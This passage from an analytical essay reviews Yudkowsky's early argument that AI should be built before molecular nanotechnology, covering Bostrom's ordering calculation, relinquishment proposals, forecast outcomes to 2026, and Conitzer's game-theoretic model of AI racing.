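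Getting the devices to the neurons could be harder. A surgeon who installed one a second would need about 2,700 years to install them all. The devices would therefore have to travel there on their own, presumably through the blood, since nearly every neuron is within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a capillary. But the brain's capillary walls keep out most foreign material, and the spaces between the cells outside them are typically only tens of nanometres wide. A computer 400 nanometres wide would have to push the cells apart. Freitas describes a much simpler computer, comparable to the first Intel microprocessor, that might be only 33 nanometres wide. That is about small enough to fit between the cells, but the computer would still need sensors, a power supply and some means of moving and communicating.

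The body would probably also react against the implants. Present electrodes are stiff, and the brain shifts slightly with every breath and heartbeat. Immune cells and scar tissue build up around the electrodes, and the signals often fade over months or years. Softer devices cause less damage. Charles Lieber's group at Harvard injected a fine electronic mesh into the brains of mice and recorded from the same neurons for eight months. A device fixed to a single neuron might do even better, but immune cells can swallow particles of about that size. The devices would also have to be extremely reliable, because if one in a million harmed its neuron, a brain would have about 86,000 damaged neurons.

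Current implants are far from this. The company Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons, and many of its threads slipped out of place within weeks. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once with electrodes has grown roughly tenfold in 17 years, from a few hundred in 2008 to several thousand. At that pace, it would take more than a century to reach every neuron in a human brain.

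Implants can do a lot with few electrodes, though. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that 256 electrodes had let a man with a paralysing disease speak through a computer, with about 97 per cent of the words correct. But this restored an ability his brain already had. To make someone more intelligent, engineers would have to know what to change, and no one yet knows which changes to billions of neurons would produce better ideas and which would cause seizures. Extra processing power would be of little use to a brain that had no good way to use it, much as a nanocomputer would be of little use without a program.

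Of the three plans, only this one needs nanotechnology, since no known alternative could place a device at every neuron of a living person. The nanotechnology would also have to be very advanced. Yudkowsky expected devices that work safely inside the body to come well after nanotechnological weapons, so anyone relying on the devices in an emergency would have to design them beforehand, trust whoever controlled the technology, or take serious risks with the patient.

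## The argument that AI must come before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky had fallback plans for a world that got nanotechnology before AI, but he expected that world to destroy itself. This is why he was in a hurry. His writings from 1999 and 2000 contain the argument in pieces, which fit together as follows:

1. At the current pace, people will have molecular nanotechnology around 2010, ten years before AI.
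2. A war fought with it, or an accident, will then probably kill everyone.
3. No ban can stop people from developing it.
4. A friendly superintelligence could prevent the disaster.
5. AI is the only route to superintelligence that people can speed up enough to arrive in time.

He concluded that people should aim to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

### Deadlines at the current rate

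In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others arrived first to speed it up. A 1995 article in *Wired* had quoted Drexler as predicting nanotechnology in 2015. Using expert guesses like this one as a starting point, Yudkowsky estimated a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and an even chance that it would arrive by 2012. After reports of technical breakthroughs and large new investments, he moved the even-chance date to 2010 or earlier. His dates were 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading.

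He used these dates to judge which technologies people could develop before nanotechnology. He put AI ten years behind nanotechnology but thought that money and programmers could speed it up fairly easily. He put uploading thirty years behind and thought it was much harder to speed up, so he concluded that it could not come first.

In a March 1999 message, Yudkowsky had compared the dates differently. His most realistic estimates were 2020 for a seed AI and before 2015 for a nanotechnological war. His earliest were 2006 for the AI and 2003 for the war, so the war came first in both cases. He put humanity's chance of survival at 30 per cent at most, but did not show how he reached that figure.

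### Why he expected a catastrophe

The best-known danger was "grey goo", in which self-copying machines escape and turn living things into more machines. Freitas calls this "global ecophagy". At the copying rate Drexler gave in 1986, a tonne of replicators would outweigh all the carbon in living things, roughly 550 billion tonnes, in about 11 hours. Real replicators would take much longer, because they would have to travel, find energy and raw materials, and shed heat.

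In January 1999, Yudkowsky predicted that researchers would naively publish what they knew and that someone would then reduce the Earth to grey goo. Brown (1999) replied on the Extropians' list that the Foresight Institute had thought a good deal about how to prevent this. A year later, Yudkowsky considered war far more likely and far more deadly than grey goo.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, also ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, and well above accidents with it. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it. Inspectors would also have trouble finding the makers, who would need no rare isotopes or large factories. Even if only governments had the technology, two roughly equal rivals would have strong reasons to arm as fast as possible and to strike first in a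 crisis.

The case for a sudden war depends on how quickly a factory can copy itself, which is an untested design figure. If copying takes an hour, as in Drexler's example, a country that starts building ten hours before its rival will have about a thousand times as many factories for as long as materials last, and few governments would feel safe waiting. If copying takes six weeks, the same head start gives the country less than 1 per cent more factories than its rival.

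Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", weakened the case that a runaway replicator could arise by accident. According to the abstract, which Boing Boing (2004) reprinted, molecular factories don't need to move about, live off natural resources, mutate or copy themselves. Someone could still build a runaway replicator, but only through deliberate and difficult engineering. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted from serious issues such as strategic competition.

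The precautions in their paper therefore don't reduce the danger of war. Bostrom had listed similar ones two years earlier, including sealed environments and dependence on chemicals that don't occur in nature. He doubted that armed forces in an arms race would follow these precautions.

### Bostrom's argument about order

Bostrom gave the most careful version of the case for developing AI first. He argued that a superintelligence could advise on policy and help people develop defences quickly, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first replicators and the first defences against them, but that nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Since people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, it is better to face them first and have its help with other dangers.

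A small calculation shows how strong this argument is. Let A be the chance that superintelligence destroys us, N the chance that nanotechnology does so if we face it alone, and n the smaller chance if we have a superintelligence to help. The chances of surviving both technologies are

AI first: (1 − A)(1 − n)

Nanotechnology first: (1 − N)(1 − A)

The factor 1 − A appears in both lines, so it does not affect which order is better. If A and N are both 30 per cent and n is 3 per cent, humanity's chance of survival is 68 per cent with AI first and 49 per cent with nanotechnology first. If A is 90 per cent, the chances fall to 9.7 and 7 per cent, but AI first is still better.

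Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in March 1999, when he wrote that people should create a superintelligence as fast as possible "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile. He argued that a superintelligence might turn out to be benevolent, whereas grey goo (runaway self-replicating nanomachines) could not choose to spare anyone.

Bostrom's argument supports developing AI before nanotechnology, but not necessarily developing AI faster, because slowing nanotechnology down would also put AI first. He recommended "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also allowed that nanotechnology might be worth having first if it matters that the first superintelligence is an uploaded person and not an AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

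### Giving up the research, or building defences

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment", a decision not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge, in his Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that small groups or even individuals would be able to use them, and their products might copy themselves. As a precedent for relinquishment, he cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which it made partly because others could easily have copied them.

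Joy's proposal covers both technologies, so neither would come first. Yudkowsky thought this was impossible. In October 1999 he wrote that both technologies would keep getting easier until a single person could develop them. Bostrom thought a fully effective ban would be extremely difficult, and that with self-copying machines one breach might be enough to kill everyone. As a last resort, he was prepared to accept a pre-emptive attack on a country that insisted on developing assemblers without controls.

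The history of biological weapons partly supports the sceptics, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. But an imperfect ban may still delay a technology, and the value of that delay depends on how people use the time.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann suggest in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* using the time to prepare a defence that needs no superintelligence. Engineers will probably be able to simulate advanced molecular machines well before they can build them. During that interval, people could openly design a network of systems that monitor one another and watch for attacks, and many countries could switch it on together. They prefer this to relying on one central power, human or artificial. The network would need far more secure computers than we have. Attackers could also use the interval, and Bostrom imagined finished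 plans for replicators circulating on the internet before anyone had an assembler. Still, if such a defence is possible, a friendly AI is not the only protection.

### When the AI is the main danger

Some of Yudkowsky's correspondents quickly saw the weakness in how the argument compared the risks of AI and nanotechnology. One, who signed as den Otter, told him that he overestimated the danger from "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and underestimated the danger from minds far beyond ours. Another, Xiaoguang Li, wrote a summary of the argument for AI first that Yudkowsky accepted, but then put the chance that a superintelligence would care about humanity at less than 1 per cent.

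Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know, but wouldn't put humanity's chance of surviving a Singularity below 10 per cent or above 60. He took for granted that people could do little to change the odds, not that a friendly AI was certain. If benevolent superintelligences were possible at all, he wrote, it would be because nothing stood in the way of creating them, and "not because we mounted a heroic effort and overcame the resistance".

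This assumption lets the factor 1 − A cancel. If the danger from AI is fixed, waiting can't reduce it and only adds the danger from nanotechnology. But if researchers can make AI safer given more time, A is smaller when AI comes later, and the two lines no longer share a factor.

How much safer AI must become to justify waiting depends on N. In the example where A and N are both 30 per cent, the delay would have to bring A below 3 per cent, so hurrying still looks sensible. Now suppose that nanotechnology is a distant or modest danger, with N at 5 per cent and n at 0.5. Waiting is then better if it brings A down from 30 per cent to 26. (The extra time might also make things worse, for instance if nanocomputers let someone run a brute-force seed AI that nobody understood.)

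Yudkowsky originally wanted to develop AI quickly because he was concerned about humanity's survival. He later came to believe that an AI would be benevolent only if its designers solved a hard problem first, so the same concern led him to favor waiting. MIRI now calls for an international halt to frontier AI development that leads towards superintelligence.

*The Plan to Singularity* presented AI as the protection against nanotechnology, but Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists nanotechnology among the new dangers that rapid progress in AI could bring. Bostrom had already noted that superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology, and he counted this as an advantage. It is an advantage only if the superintelligence and whoever controls it can be trusted with nanotechnology.

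### What happened to the forecasts

| Technology | Yudkowsky's date in 2000 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier | A few flat structures of carbon atoms, but no assembler |
| AI | 2020 | Models that do much skilled mental work, but no seed AI that has passed human level by itself |
| Raised intelligence through a link between brain and computer | 2020 | Implants that restore lost abilities |
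| Uploading | 2040 | Not yet due; no complete emulation of even a roundworm |

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast was the worst miss, because the technology did not arrive within the range to which he had given a 95 per cent probability. Supporters can reasonably blame funding for some of this. The large investments that led him to bring his date forward were real, and the US government has since spent tens of billions of dollars on nanotechnology in the broad sense, but hardly any of this money went to mechanosynthesis. His dates assumed that work would continue at its pace at the time, and there was very little work on the kind of nanotechnology he was forecasting.

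Underestimating the difficulty was probably the larger error. Moriarty's group had a five-year grant and still gave up on diamond after ten months. The Ottawa company has a dedicated team and much better instruments than anyone had in 2000, but it is still placing a few atoms at a time near absolute zero. More money would presumably have produced these results some years earlier, but it is hard to see how it could have produced an assembler by 2010. Nobody has run a large programme, so the effects of difficulty and limited funding can't be fully separated.

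Yudkowsky's reasoning also had a flaw that more money would not have fixed. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes a 1999 essay in which Yudkowsky pointed out that machines could already make any DNA sequence and that microscopes could already place single atoms. He wrote that people could have nanotechnology overnight if they had 100K of information from the future. That may be true, but there are about 10^240,000 possible 100-kilobyte files, so the small size of the answer doesn't show that it could be found quickly.

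Yudkowsky's date for AI held up much better than his idea of how people would build it. In 2001 the Singularity Institute expected its own AI to pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Yudkowsky had estimated that the first stage of the work would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. He seems to have been wrong mainly about method, since he expected a few people to write a mind by hand. Garfinkel criticizes a similar expectation in Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, that a small team could program such a mind with little computing power. He thinks that later progress, which has needed huge amounts of computing power and data, fits Hanson's side better. One of the better predictions in *The Plan to Singularity* was its original statement that a private effort would probably be too slow and that "it'll take an industry",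 but Yudkowsky dropped this idea within months.

Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky has a habit of making dramatic forecasts with too much confidence. He admits that he picked his examples to show this and that a full list would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Yudkowsky was also only about twenty at the time, and has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003.

The race argument's important mistake was about the gap between the dates. Nanotechnology was not about to arrive, so there was no deadline. If the institute had built its AI by 2010 with the beliefs its founder held in 1999, it would have tried to avoid a war that was not coming by accepting a chance of disaster that he himself put at 40 per cent or more.

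### A rival's AI as the reason to hurry

People still make the argument, but with a different threat in place of nanotechnology. Shulman (2011) observed that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, so an arms race could push states to move quickly even if they would prefer to go slowly. Companies now reason similarly that if they don't start recursive self-improvement, someone else will.

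Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, tests this reasoning with game theory. Two players each decide whether to start a process of recursive self-improvement. Starting one gives that player a benefit of 1 and gives the other player no benefit. Each process also does expected damage r to both players. The table shows one player's payoffs. In its last row, Conitzer assumes instead that a second process adds no further risk, as would be the case if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does.

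| r | Second process adds risk | Both start | Only you start | Only your rival starts | Neither starts | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Start |
| 3/4 | yes | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Start |
| 3/2 | yes | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Don't start |
| 3/2 | no | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Do what your rival does |

People often describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by starting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither started. Only the second row fits that description. When the risks add up, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if r is between 1/2 and 1. If r is lower, both players gain from going ahead, and if it is higher, starting is a mistake even if your rival has already started.

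The last row comes closest to the case people make for racing. If your rival is going to start anyway, the danger exists whatever you do, so you may as well have the benefits. But if your rival holds back, you should too. Conitzer compares the players to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and one lit candle is enough to burn the house down. Neither would light one if they lived there alone, but each may do so because they expect the other to. He suggests they might have got into this position by habit, having always lit tiny candles safely until one day the shops had only huge ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

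With the same payoffs, starting gives you −1/2 whatever your rival does, while holding back gives you −3/2 if your rival starts and 0 otherwise. Starting is therefore the better choice only if you think the chance that your rival will start is above one in three. If r is 10, that chance has to be above 90 per cent. People who believe the technology is more dangerous therefore need better evidence that someone else is about to use it before starting themselves.

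Conitzer's model is deliberately simple. It gives both players the same r, although in practice the player who sees the least danger is the most likely to start. Conitzer also doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to put a number on them. The model leaves out the strongest reason for racing: a careful developer who finishes first might stop a careless one. This repeats the 1999 idea of a friendly superintelligence, and it requires the careful developer to know how to make such an AI while working in a hurry.

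The new argument is weaker than the old one in one respect. A company that hurries towards recursive self-improvement gives its rivals a reason to hurry too, which makes them more likely to start it, whereas Yudkowsky's haste to build an AI did not make anyone else more likely to start a nanotechnological war.
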